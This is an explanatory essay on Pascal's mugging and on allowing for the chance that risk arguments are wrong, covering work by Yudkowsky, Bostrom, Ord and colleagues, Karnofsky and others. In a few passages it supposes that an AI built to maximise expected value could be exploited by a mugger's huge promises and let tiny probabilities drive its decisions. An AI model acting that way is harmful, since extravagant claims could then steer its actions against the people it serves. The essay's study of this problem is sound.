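# Pascal's mugging, the chance that an argument is wrong, and the debate over AI risk

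## What is Pascal's mugging, and why does it matter that an argument may be wrong?

Pascal's mugging is a problem in decision theory, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty. A stranger promises or threatens something enormous, gives no good evidence for it, and asks for a small payment. Someone who multiplies the size of each outcome by its probability may conclude that they should pay, however little they believe the stranger, because the stranger can always name a bigger number. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, coined the name in 2007 after Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that an infinite reward in heaven makes belief in God the better bet at almost any odds. Unlike the wager, the mugging involves a finite payoff.

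A separate line of work, in risk assessment, also deals with very small probabilities. A scientist may calculate that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening, but the calculation may contain a mistake, and mistakes are much more common than one in a billion. This problem and Pascal's mugging both concern how small a probability anyone can justifiably assign. Both also come up in the debate over AI risk, where critics have called concern about AI catastrophe a Pascal's mugging.

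The victim gets into trouble by following an ordinary rule, which is to choose the act with the highest expected value. An act's expected value is the sum of its possible outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains this with an umbrella, using the term "expected utility", where utility is a number for how good an outcome is. The chance of rain is 60%. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 whether or not it rains, since the walker stays dry but has to carry it. Leaving it at home is worth 10 if the day is dry and 0 if it rains, so its expected value is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. That is less than 5, so the walker should take the umbrella.

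According to the encyclopedia's companion entry, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022), the prevailing theory of how to pursue one's ends is to choose the act with the highest expected value. The entry lists infinite or unbounded value among four major challenges to the theory. The mugger exploits the fact that the theory doesn't limit how large a value can be.

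### Five dollars or 3^^^^3 lives

In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger asks for five dollars and says that otherwise he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The story requires that our world is a computer simulation and that the stranger has access to the machine running it.

The carets stand for arrows in a notation that the computer scientist Donald Knuth devised for writing very large numbers. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 is 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation, so 3^^3 is 3^(3^3), or 3^27, which is 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, so 3^^^3 is a tower of threes about 7.6 trillion levels high, with each three the exponent of the one below. Writing that number out in ordinary digits would take far more material than the observable universe contains. The fourth arrow repeats the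 three-arrow operation.

The natural response is that the story is absurd, and a standard way to quantify its absurdity is with a complexity prior. A prior is the probability a person gives a hypothesis before considering the evidence. A complexity prior, which is a formal version of Occam's razor, halves that probability for each extra bit in the shortest computer program that generates the hypothesis. In a follow-up post, *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky works through a 20-bit hypothesis, which has prior odds of about a million to one against it. Raising it to even odds takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,048,576, meaning the evidence is 1,048,576 times as probable if the hypothesis is true as it is if the hypothesis is false.

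That penalty is large enough to defeat moderately outlandish promises. Suppose the mugger offers to save a googol lives, a 1 followed by a hundred zeros. A full description of his story would have to include the physics of the outer universe and the workings of his mind. If that description is longer than 332 bits, the story's prior probability is below one in a googol, and the offer is worth less than one life in expectation.

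If the mugger promises a googolplex, which is a 1 followed by a googol zeros, his story would have to be on the order of a googol bits long for its prior to cancel the number, and it is far shorter than that. The prior depends on the length of the program, not on its running time or memory use, so computing a gigantic number lowers the prior very little if a short program can do it. If the whole story takes 1,000 bits, its prior is about 10⁻³⁰¹, and multiplying a googolplex by that removes only 301 of its googol zeros. Adding another arrow to 3^^^3 lengthens the description by a few bits, which divides the prior by a modest factor but multiplies the number of lives by a vastly larger one. Yudkowsky gives the example of a probability with enough zeros after the decimal point to fill the Bible, which multiplied by 3^^^^3 still gives roughly 3^^^^3.

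He considered penalising hypotheses that need a lot of computing time or memory. But this penalty would also favour the view that the galaxies are small lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop takes less computation. In 2007 he had no solution that satisfied him, and part of his worry was about AI. A person can dismiss the mugger without knowing why, but an AI built to run this calculation would act on the result. Unless the tiny probabilities on either side cancelled exactly, the difference would outweigh every other consideration in its decisions. A later proposal, the leverage penalty, lowers the prior of any hypothesis on which you affect many people, in proportion to their number.

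The problem arises even without a mugger. Peter de Blanc, a mathematician with whom Yudkowsky had discussed it, proved a general version in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007). The paper considers an agent that gives some positive probability to every computable hypothesis consistent with its observations. The probabilities may shrink quickly along the list of hypotheses, but they must stay above some computable lower bound. The largest outcome predicted so far on the list overtakes every computable function infinitely often, including the one that limits how fast the probabilities shrink. Infinitely many terms in the expected-value sum therefore have a size of at least 1, so the sum does not converge. For a computable measure of value, the sums converge only if the measure has an upper and a lower bound.

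*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to agents choosing between whole policies, and the simplest repair it suggests is also a bound on utility. But with a bound, saving more lives would have to add almost no utility beyond some point.

### The wallet and the happy days

In *Pascal's mugging* (2009), Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, turned the problem into a three-page dialogue for philosophers. A mugger stops Pascal in a dark alley, realizes he has forgotten his gun, and instead offers to pay Pascal ten times the contents of his wallet tomorrow if he hands it over now. Pascal puts the chance that the man will keep his word at one in a thousand, so the mugger raises the offer to two thousand times the contents. Pascal still refuses. He reasons, sensibly, that the more the man promises, the less likely he is to pay, and that he probably doesn't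 have the money anyway.

The mugger takes that defence away by asking for a probability before he names an amount. He says that he has magic powers and can deliver any finite amount of happiness, and he asks how probable it is that he has them and will keep any promise he makes, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra days of happy life in exchange for the wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. The expected gain is 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 days, or 99 after subtracting the wallet. Pascal values every happy day equally, without any upper limit and without aversion to risk, and he can find no flaw in the mathematics, so he hands the wallet over.

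Pascal loses when he commits to a probability before hearing how large the promised reward is. Much of the later debate is about whether he could have avoided this.

In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky objects that 10¹⁸ is far too small to raise the problem he had meant. For the stakes to outweigh the improbability that a complexity prior assigns, he says, the number must involve at least two exponentiations, something like a googolplex, and he would readily put the chance that a random person has such powers below one in 10¹⁸. He is right that a complexity prior easily handles Bostrom's offer, but the dialogue doesn't depend on the particular figure. Had Pascal said one in 10³⁰, the mugger could have promised 10³² days, because Pascal's stated credence already covered any promise. Yudkowsky's case shows that, under one widely used prior, probabilities can shrink more slowly than the promised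 stakes grow. Bostrom's shows that anyone who names a fixed probability, by whatever method, and then lets the other party choose the stakes can be offered stakes large enough to outweigh it.

### The chance that the estimate itself is wrong

Pascal makes up his 10⁻¹⁶ on the spot, and the mugger encourages him not to go too low by reminding him that "we are all fallible". Scientific risk estimates have much better credentials, but their authors are fallible too. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out what follows from that. (The *Journal of Risk Research* carried the published version in 2010.)

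Let X be the event whose probability is wanted, here a catastrophe, and let A be the claim that the argument estimating it is sound. A report that puts the risk at one in a billion gives the probability of X on the assumption that A is true, written P(X|A). Anyone deciding what to do needs P(X), and the two are related by a basic rule of probability:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The report leaves out the second term of the sum. In the paper's worked example, the argument looks very solid, with only a one in a thousand chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues also put the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand if the argument is flawed. The first term is then just under one in a billion, and the second is a thousandth of a thousandth, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility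 of error. The same holds when experts call an event impossible. They may have shown that P(X|A) is zero, but P(X) is still above zero as long as they might be mistaken.

Correcting an estimate in this way is argument-failure reasoning. The size of the correction depends heavily on P(X|not A), the input people know least about. If this probability had been one in a million in the example, the total would have been about two in a billion, and hardly anyone would care about the difference.

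There is at least some evidence about the other input, the chance of a flaw. The raw retraction rate in a large database of biomedical papers was about 6 in 100,000. A statistical model estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. The raw rate has since risen. *Characteristics of retracted research papers before and during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports 14,717 retractions among the 24.5 million papers that PubMed indexed from 1999 to 2022, or 6 in 10,000. Neither rate measures honest error well, because some retractions are for misconduct and many flawed papers are not retracted.

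Ord and colleagues also looked at simpler tasks where people have strong reasons to be careful. Hospital staff give the wrong drug dose roughly 1 to 2% of the time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Audits of working spreadsheets find errors in about 88% of them. Most of these errors would not overturn a conclusion, so the percentages can't be used directly as P(not A). But they suggest that one in a billion is a very optimistic error rate for a long scientific argument.

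The paper separates an argument's calculations, its model of the situation and its background theory, since any one of them can be wrong while the others are right. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. The error in Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was in the background theory, as nobody at the time knew about radioactive decay.

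### Thirty steps and a collider

The paper's main test case comes from particle physics. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) started up at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, some people worried that it might produce a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that would convert the whole planet into more of itself. Physicists answered that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. An influential calculation based on this argument put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

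That calculation takes around 30 steps. Ord and colleagues point out that if each step has only a one in ten thousand chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere is about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk the calculation was meant to establish.

The wider safety argument did have a flaw, which came to light only after the collider had been running for five years. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, noticed that the Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however many others have been destroyed. They repaired the argument with data on when planets form and arrived at a new bound of one in a trillion per year.

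The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* (2005) that their argument itself contained "a fundamental error". He argued that the date of the Earth's formation is evidence about the rate of catastrophes only if they can also prevent planets from forming, and most of the proposed catastrophes could not. He also objected that the calculation assumed natural collisions pose at least a thousand times the risk of accelerators, which was far less certain than a bound of one in a trillion required. Tegmark and Bostrom thanked him in a revised version for spotting loopholes. They now used the existence of old stars and intact planets to rule out most of the scenarios, and the Earth's formation date for the remaining one, vacuum decay. They kept the factor of a thousand and the bound of one in a trillion.

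So experts got this argument wrong more than once, which supports a fairly high P(not A). The case gives less support for raising P(X|not A), because an argument can be wrong while its conclusion is right. When the flaw was found, the new estimate was lower than the old one, and nobody had identified a mechanism that made the collider dangerous.

A second argument also helps if it fails independently of the first, because the chance that both are flawed is smaller than the chance that either one is. Ord and colleagues credit a safety analysis of the later Large Hadron Collider with giving three such arguments about black holes, each of which matters only if the ones before it fail. They still thought the analysis left too much of the risk unexamined.

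### Where the correction stops mattering

The paper describes two limits of its method. First, the correction hardly matters for moderate estimates. The same small allowance for error that doubles a risk of 0.001% to 0.002% raises a risk of 10% only to 10.001%. Second, the correction lowers extremely high estimates, because an event that an argument makes almost certain becomes less certain if the argument may be flawed. Both limits follow from the formula, in which P(X) is a weighted average of P(X|A) and P(X|not A). Doubt about an argument always moves the estimate towards what one would believe without the argument, which is almost certainly higher when the estimated risk is one in a billion.

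One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. According to the paper, with no plausible mechanism either way, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel out.

The mugger is harder to dismiss than the pencil because he ties the enormous outcome to one particular act. Anyone who puts the probability that he keeps his promise at 10⁻¹⁶ has some argument for that figure, and the chance that the argument is flawed is surely greater than 10⁻¹⁶. If so, the probability should go up, perhaps by a great deal, which strengthens the mugger's case. But the mugger also has an argument, which goes from his bare word, through a probability and a multiplication, to the conclusion that Pascal should pay. Any of those steps may be faulty too, which raises the question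 of whether the chance of error favors the mugger or Pascal.

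## Does the chance of being wrong force you to pay the mugger?

The mugger can make his case from the formula for P(X) alone. Let X be the event that he keeps his promise, and let A be the claim that Pascal's argument for disbelieving him is sound. Neither term of the sum can be negative, so P(X) is at least as large as the second term:

P(X) ≥ P(X|not A) P(not A)

Ord and colleagues applied this inequality to the Large Hadron Collider. If 1,000 expected deaths is the most anyone should accept from running the machine, the right-hand side has to be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. The same inequality sets a minimum probability that Pascal must give to the mugger delivering. Suppose he allows a one in a thousand chance that his argument is flawed, and a one in a trillion chance that the mugger delivers if it is. The minimum is then 10⁻¹⁵, so an offer of 10¹⁷ happy days is worth at least 100 days in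 expectation.

Pascal could justify refusing if P(X|not A) shrinks as fast as the offer grows, because then no offer is large enough to make up for the low probability. But he needs a reason to think it shrinks that fast. A complexity prior doesn't provide one, though the leverage penalty might.

### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson proposed, in a comment under Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging*, that states of the world in which many people suffer should have a low correlation with what any random person claims to be able to bring about. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky turns this into a counting argument. Someone counts as "solely responsible" for an outcome if the chain of causes behind it runs through no more than ten people's decisions, so at most ten people can be solely responsible for any one outcome. If at most ten such outcomes can settle any one person's fate, then someone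 drawn at random from everyone in reality has at most a 100/N chance of being solely responsible for the fate of N people. The tens are arbitrary, but with any fixed numbers in their place, the limit would still shrink in proportion as N grows.

If the probability that the mugger can deliver N lives is exactly 1/N, every offer has an expected value of one life, whether the mugger promises a thousand or 3^^^3. One life for five dollars is still a good deal. In one of Yudkowsky's dialogues, the victim even haggles the price down to a penny for 3^^^3/500 lives. A worse problem is that there are infinitely many possible offers, and if each is worth one life, their total value is infinite. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with a complexity prior, so that longer hypotheses count for less and the sum should converge.

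Readers soon raised objections. One imagined a mugger who runs simulated civilisations one after another. In each, he offers a few chosen people the chance to keep a speck of dust out of one person's eye in each of the next googolplex simulations. Perhaps one person in a billion in that world really does have enormous influence, so the counting argument hardly lowers the probability that the offer is real. No single decision settles anyone's fate, but a googolplex of dust specks still adds up to a great deal of harm. Another reader objected to the whole approach, arguing that probabilities should follow the evidence about the world and should not be changed because the utility sums give unwelcome results. Hanson agreed that the penalty seemed to deal with the basic problem, though he expected people to come up with more scenarios that cause trouble for it.

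### The man who can't believe his eyes

The "Muggle" in Yudkowsky's title is a victim who takes the penalty literally. After he refuses to pay, the mugger tears open the sky, and people in the next street start screaming. He still refuses, because he gave the claim that he could save a googolplex lives a prior probability of one in a googolplex. Overcoming that prior would take something like a googol bits of evidence, more than his senses can take in. Any experience he has is more likely to come from his neurons rearranging themselves by accident than from an honest offer to save that many lives.

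A few days later, a colleague at his physics institute shows him some simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. He rejects these too, because if they were true, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to create about a googolplex people, which would give people alive today influence over that many lives. By applying a penalty meant for con men, he has rejected a theory of physics because of its ethical implications.

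The penalty works much better at the scale of the known universe. Yudkowsky supposes, very roughly, that the reachable galaxies could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that what happens to them depends on the 10¹¹ humans who have lived so far. Allowing ten decisive occasions for each unit of life, the prior probability of being one of those humans is 10¹¹ × 10 / 10⁸⁰, or 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming those odds takes about 226 bits of evidence, since 2²²⁶ is about 10⁶⁸, and he estimates that the eyes supply around a megabit every second. Looking around a room is therefore enough, provided that only early Earthlings have such experiences. If there are 10²⁰ simulations of the room for every real one, the experience is much weaker evidence of being an early Earthling, and the person's expected influence shrinks accordingly.

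So under the penalty, people can still believe that they matter a great deal if their experiences are as rare as the influence they claim. That is possible for 10⁸⁰ but not for a googolplex, which is 10^(10¹⁰⁰), because Yudkowsky's most generous limit on the likelihood ratio that a century of human experience could supply is 10^(10²⁶).

He then noticed that the victim could pay without being convinced. Suppose the gap in the sky is a billion times as probable if the mugger is telling the truth as it is if he is lying. Seeing it raises the probability that the mugger will save 3^^^3 people from 1/3^^^3 to 10⁹/3^^^3, which is still far too small to call belief. But the expected number of lives saved is now a billion, so the victim hands over his five dollars even though he still thinks the mugger is lying. An offer of 3^^^4 lives would also have come to a billion expected lives, so the mugger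 gains nothing by naming a bigger number, and whether the victim pays depends on the strength of the evidence.

That seems to be how a sensible person would behave, at least from the outside. Yudkowsky himself found the reasoning "a bit suspicious", and it made him nervous that someone could watch the sky split open and still assign a probability of 10⁹/3^^^3.

### How sure can anyone be of the penalty?

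All of this assumes that the leverage penalty is right, and the chance that it isn't brings back the floor on the probability of the mugger's offer. Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that the penalty has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being mistaken, and that if it is mistaken, the mugger's offer to save a googolplex lives has an ordinary complexity prior of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The probability that the offer is genuine is then at least 10⁻³ × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰³. Multiplying a googolplex by that removes only 103 of its googol zeros, so accepting the offer still has by far the higher expected value.

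Being more confident in the penalty barely helps. At a one in a trillion chance of error, the offer's value loses 112 zeros instead of 103. To bring that value below one life, Pascal would have to put the chance that the penalty is mistaken at roughly one in a googolplex. Nobody can be that sure of the principle, which began as a blog comment. Yudkowsky thought it quite plausible that somebody would "kick holes" in his version, possibly within an hour of posting it.

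De Blanc's theorem gives the same result without invented figures. It covers any prior that stays above some positive computable bound. A prior with the leverage penalty isn't covered, because it shrinks as fast as the outcomes grow and so falls below every such bound. But if Pascal reserves a fixed share of his belief, however small, for a complexity prior without the penalty, his overall prior stays above that share of the complexity prior. The theorem then applies again, and with unbounded utility his expected values don't converge.

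He could instead doubt the floor argument. Ord and colleagues considered the same objection to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that readers should take safety reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion risk in their example would still be about one in 10 million, a hundred times the reported figure. In the mugger's case, a 90% chance that the floor argument is worthless only lowers the floor from 10⁻¹⁰³ to 10⁻¹⁰⁴.

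A commenter under *Pascal's Mugging* used similar reasoning against the other standard repair, a limit on how bad or good an outcome can be. He wrote that nobody is entitled to assume such a limit, even if they think they can see a proof of it. He cited *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. The confidence "inside" an argument, P(X|A), assumes the argument is sound, while the confidence "outside" it, P(X), allows for the chance that it isn't. The objection is less secure here than against the leverage penalty, because a bound on utility describes what Pascal values, and it isn't obvious that he should average over possible value scales as he does over possible worlds.

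### Ten million tickets

In *Pascal's Muggle*, the mugger makes the floor argument by asking whether Yudkowsky, with his "error-prone neural brain", could really make 3^^^3 statements one after another and be wrong only about once. Yudkowsky says no, but he still won't pay. He says he will certainly be wrong about all sorts of things, but that can't raise the probability of every statement above its prior, because his probabilities would then add up to more than 1.

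To see what he means, suppose a lottery has ten million tickets and exactly one will win. Someone who knows that they get at least one statement in a thousand wrong might conclude that no ticket's chance can be below one in a thousand. The chances would then add up to at least 10,000, when they should add up to 1. Misprints and rigged draws do happen, but the tickets have to share the probability of such mistakes. Ord and colleagues accept this point, and cite Yudkowsky's earlier remark that nobody could run a lottery if people couldn't correctly predict probabilities below one in a million. If there are infinitely many rival hypotheses, no minimum probability above zero can apply to all of them.

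This rules out a uniform floor, but the mugger doesn't need one. A complexity prior gives short hypotheses more probability than long ones, and its total is no more than 1, yet it is the prior that made Pascal vulnerable to the mugger. The mixture in the illustration above also stays within that limit. It gives 999 parts in 1,000 to a prior with the leverage penalty and one part to a prior without it, and if neither adds up to more than 1, the mixture doesn't either.

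One of Yudkowsky's readers argued from the same constraint that the probability that exactly N people exist must eventually fall faster than 1/N, or the probabilities for all the values of N would add up to infinity. That would make 3^^^3 people improbable enough to cancel out their number. Another reader pointed out that 3^^^3 is an exception. Nearly all numbers of about that size have no short description, so a complexity prior gives them almost no probability, but 3^^^3 can be written in a few symbols. The mugger can only offer numbers he can name, so any number that large he offers will also be an exception.

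A more modest version of Yudkowsky's reply still holds. Unless something singles out a particular story, the fact that people can be wrong is no reason to raise its probability, just as it is no reason to expect a particular lottery ticket to win. Yudkowsky thinks a story has to pass some test before anyone needs to wonder whether they are rejecting it too confidently, but he doesn't say what the test is. The closest he comes is to ask for evidence.

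### Evidence that hasn't happened

In an imagined scene in the same dialogue, the sky opens again, and Yudkowsky's character hands over the five dollars and offers to listen carefully to anything the mugger has to say about why the prior was wrong. Back in the alley, under a normal sky, the mugger points out that Yudkowsky's character has just admitted what would convince him. The mugger argues that no evidence could have had a likelihood ratio above 10^(10²⁶), so the character must already give the story a probability of at least one in 10^(10²⁶), which is high enough to justify paying when 3^^^3 lives are at stake.

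Yudkowsky refuses to pay, and concedes that he is being logically incoherent. He argues that nobody has the computing power to see everything their beliefs imply. Someone might give a mathematical theorem a 50% chance of being true and then see a lemma that makes it look almost certain. They have learned nothing new about the world, only that they misjudged what their own axioms imply. Strong evidence for a supposedly near-impossible event should likewise make people reconsider their original estimate. Someone who gave a claim a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and then sees evidence favouring it by 10¹⁰ to 1 should not simply move to 10⁻⁹⁰. They should ask whether the evidence is weaker than it seems, and whether 10⁻¹⁰⁰ was ever a sensible figure. They need to have actually seen such evidence, though, rather than imagined it.

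This would let the physicist look at the equations and decide that his penalty was wrong. It is also argument-failure reasoning, since seeing evidence that would be almost impossible if an argument were right is a good reason to doubt the argument.

The difficulty arises before the sky opens. Suppose Pascal thinks there is a one in 10²⁰ chance that the sky will open on request, and that if it did, he would give the mugger a one in 100 chance of being honest. By the ordinary rules of probability, he must already give the mugger at least a one in 10²² chance of being honest. To refuse to pay, he has to avoid multiplying those two numbers. That may be a reasonable policy for a person in an alley, but it is much less satisfactory for an AI, and Yudkowsky had raised the problem because of its implications for programming one. He admitted that this part of his proposal was underspecified, and after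 a reader objected to his calling the problem "semi-open", he changed it to "wide-open".

### Many muggers

According to the pencil reply, the probability that dropping the pencil will end the world can't be zero, but not dropping it is just as likely to end the world. In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) apply the same reasoning to the mugging in a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue.

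Their Pascal first tries to manage without it. He gives a promise of x happy days a probability of 1/(10⁶ × (x + 1,000)), so the expected value of any promise is less than a millionth of a day. The mugger then introduces his Boss, who says that for any promise of x days, another 2ˣ people like him are silently promising the same. When Pascal includes their promises, the sum for the expected value no longer converges. He gives the Boss's story a probability of one in 10¹⁸ and multiplies the sum by that, but it still doesn't converge. He could choose probabilities that fall more steeply as the promises grow, but he would only be fitting them to the answer he wants.

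A stranger then asks Pascal to consider what might happen if he refuses. Someone else in the alley might give him 10¹⁸ happy days for refusing. That is absurd, but Pascal has no reason to think it less likely than the mugger's story. The mugger's trick was to mention only one of these remote possibilities. When Pascal counts both, they cancel, and he can keep his wallet without giving up expected value.

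Hiller and Hasan don't want people to use this as an excuse to ignore every small risk. A possibility cancels out only if the alternative choice carries a matching one. The slight harm from a car's exhaust doesn't cancel out, because driving is more likely to make the climate worse than better. The chance that the mugger knocks Pascal out doesn't either, because Pascal can reduce it by stepping back.

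Yudkowsky had already rejected this kind of reply. In *Pascal's Mugging* he accepted that it works against Pascal's original wager, where a rival god can offer an equal and opposite infinity, but finite quantities cancel only if they match exactly. In the comments he supposed that two probabilities differ by only 2 to the power of minus a googolplex. Multiplied by 3^^^^3 lives, that difference still comes to about 3^^^^3. He added in *Pascal's Muggle* that even a perfect balance beforehand wouldn't last once the mugger says he will save people, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if someone about to kill them were exactly as likely to say the same thing.

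Hiller and Hasan answer that Pascal has to go by what he can tell. One set of possibilities may in some objective sense be more likely than the other, but he has no grounds for favouring either. That is convincing for the pencil, where nothing distinguishes dropping it from holding on to it. The mugger, however, has made a specific promise, and Hiller and Hasan themselves treat his behaviour as evidence. They argue that a being with unlimited powers would hardly need a wallet, so asking for one makes it less likely that he has them. If this favours either choice, it favours refusing. But with stakes this large, even a slight difference in probability would give refusing an astronomically higher expected value, and Pascal would have to refuse even at gunpoint.

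## Can the same doubt justify refusing the mugger?

The mugger's argument also relies on an estimate, the enormous expected value of paying him, which may be just as unreliable. Charity evaluators face a milder version of the problem when a rough calculation makes a donation look extremely effective. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued that people should adjust such estimates towards what they already had reason to expect, and adjust the roughest ones the most.

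He starts with two restaurants, one with three reviews averaging 5 stars and another with 200 averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, adjusts for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, all at the site's average score of 3.66. By that formula, the first restaurant scores (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) / 13, or 3.97, and the second scores 4.70.

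Karnofsky treats good deeds in the same way. His prior for how much good an action does is a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone then estimates that paying the mugger is worth V, but the estimate is so rough that its error has a standard deviation of V too. Bayes's rule combines the two by averaging their means, weighting each by one over the square of its standard deviation. The prior gets a weight of 1 and the estimate gets 1/V², so the adjusted value is

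V / (V² + 1)

which is just under 1/V. A claim of 10 shrinks to about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001, so the more the mugger promises, the less his offer is worth.

The obvious reply is that even if the mugger's estimate is 99.99% likely to be worthless, the offer is still worth 0.0001 × V, which grows with V. This reply gives the estimate a fixed weight, as in the formula that Ord and colleagues use, so a large enough promise always justifies paying. In Karnofsky's calculation, the weight is 1/(V² + 1), which falls faster than the promise grows.

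But a bell curve describes the mugger's offer poorly, because the offer is worth either V or nothing. Karnofsky's prior also gives extraordinary actions almost no probability, since the curve's height at 10 is only about 2 × 10⁻²² of its height at 0. Defenders of charities that work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's long-term potential) objected that such a prior rules out very large benefits before anyone looks at the evidence. If there is any fixed chance that the right prior falls more slowly than 1/V, the mugger regains his advantage, just as he did when Pascal doubted the leverage penalty.

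Karnofsky agreed that his adjustment does not rule out existential-risk charities in general. In the GiveWell post, he objected to people who thought that "any imaginable probability of success" made these charities the best choice. Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, also said that he was adjusting the value of the action, not giving the mugger's claim a minuscule probability. Other uses of the money might have equally large effects that nobody has noticed.

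Karnofsky's example is a charity that might save 10⁵⁰ future lives. A donor who feels too unsure to put the chance below one in a million ends up certain that the donation is worth 10⁴⁴ lives. Karnofsky thinks confusion about a probability should not produce confidence in a surprising conclusion. The donor's guess is so rough that it should barely change what they already thought about giving to charities. He refuses the mugger for the same reason, that the estimate is bad. He doesn't mind small probabilities, and would happily pay a dollar for a reliable 10/N chance of saving N lives, however large N is.

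The mathematics doesn't fully support this, though it matches most people's instincts. Karnofsky later added a note saying that his model uses medians because very fat-tailed distributions gave unrealistically high means. He believed the same points held for means but had not worked out an example. Expected value is a mean, though, and the mugger's argument depends on the rare, enormous outcomes that pull a mean far above the median.

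### Going second

Pascal's mistake may have been to name a number before the mugger did. *Counting on numbers* (Baumann 2009), published directly after Bostrom's dialogue in the journal *Analysis*, describes a game in which two players each name a number and the higher number wins. Few people would agree to go first. In another version, the first player names n, the second names m, and the second player wins if m × 1/n is greater than 1. This is the same game, because the second player still wins exactly when m is greater than n. Pascal plays it when he names a probability and lets the mugger answer with a number of days.

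Baumann suggests that Pascal's credence should depend on how much the mugger promises. *Pascal’s Mugging as an epistemic problem* objects that the mugger would use the same magic to deliver any amount, so what matters is whether he has the magic. Pascal's credence that he will receive N happy days is the chance that the mugger has unlimited powers multiplied by the chance that, if he does, he keeps his promise. The first chance doesn't depend on N, so to justify refusing, the second would have to fall at least as fast as 1/N. It is hard to see why someone who can create happy days without effort would keep a promise of 10¹⁰ of them but break a promise of 10³⁰.

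Pascal could also refuse to give any odds until he hears the offer. Hiller and Hasan have their Pascal try this. Their mugger replies that a probability is only a judgement about how likely something is, and that Pascal can revise it when he learns more. If he refuses to make that judgement because someone might exploit it, it isn't clear which other judgements he should refuse to make.

### Planning for mistakes

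In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) works out how much Pascal gains by allowing for his own errors. In this sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal has already lost one wallet and expects to meet another mugger tomorrow. His friend Arnauld suggests that he choose a plan now, using his present probabilities, and bind himself to it. If Pascal could be sure of judging tomorrow's evidence correctly, he should plan to accept every offer that looks good at the time. But mistaking a probability of 10⁻¹⁹ for one of 10⁻¹⁶ is enough to make a bad offer look good, and people are unreliable with numbers that small.

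Russell's simpler model has two equally common types of mugger. Given how he looks, a "High" mugger has a 10⁻¹⁶ probability of being honest, and a "Low" mugger has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. Pascal can't tell them apart and guesses at random, so whatever he guesses, the probability that the mugger is honest averages about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. The mugger asks for Pascal's estimate and then offers enough happy days to make the deal look worth 1.5 times the wallet, which is worth one such day.

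If Pascal guesses High, the mugger offers 1.5 × 10¹⁶ days. Multiplied by 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, that is worth about 0.75 of a day, so Pascal should plan to refuse. If he guesses Low, the mugger has to offer 1.5 × 10²⁰ days to make the deal look equally good. Multiplied by the same number, that is worth about 7,500 days, so Pascal should plan to accept. He ends up paying only the muggers who seem less honest, because a very low estimate is more likely to be too low.

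Even in the High case, the correction only halves the offer's value, so the offer from Bostrom's mugger, which looked worth 100 days, would still be worth about 50. Pascal also objects that if his guesses carry no information, he should ignore them and stick to the average. Arnauld accepts that for this model, but says that real impressions of a stranger carry some information, and Pascal can misjudge how much.

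Russell's other model therefore lets the estimates be partly informative. It expresses each probability p as its log odds, the base-10 logarithm of p/(1 − p). For tiny probabilities, this is nearly the same as counting orders of magnitude, so 10⁻¹⁶ has log odds of about −16. Pascal's errors follow a bell curve on this scale, which makes him as likely to guess ten times too high as ten times too low.

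Errors like these push expected values upwards, even though they sound unbiased. If the true probability is 10⁻¹⁵, guesses of 10⁻¹⁴ and 10⁻¹⁶ are equally far off in orders of magnitude, but the high guess is too high by 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ and the low guess is too low by 0.9 × 10⁻¹⁵. The average of 10⁻¹⁴, 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹⁶ is 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁵, nearly four times the true value. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the average guess is about 14 times too high.

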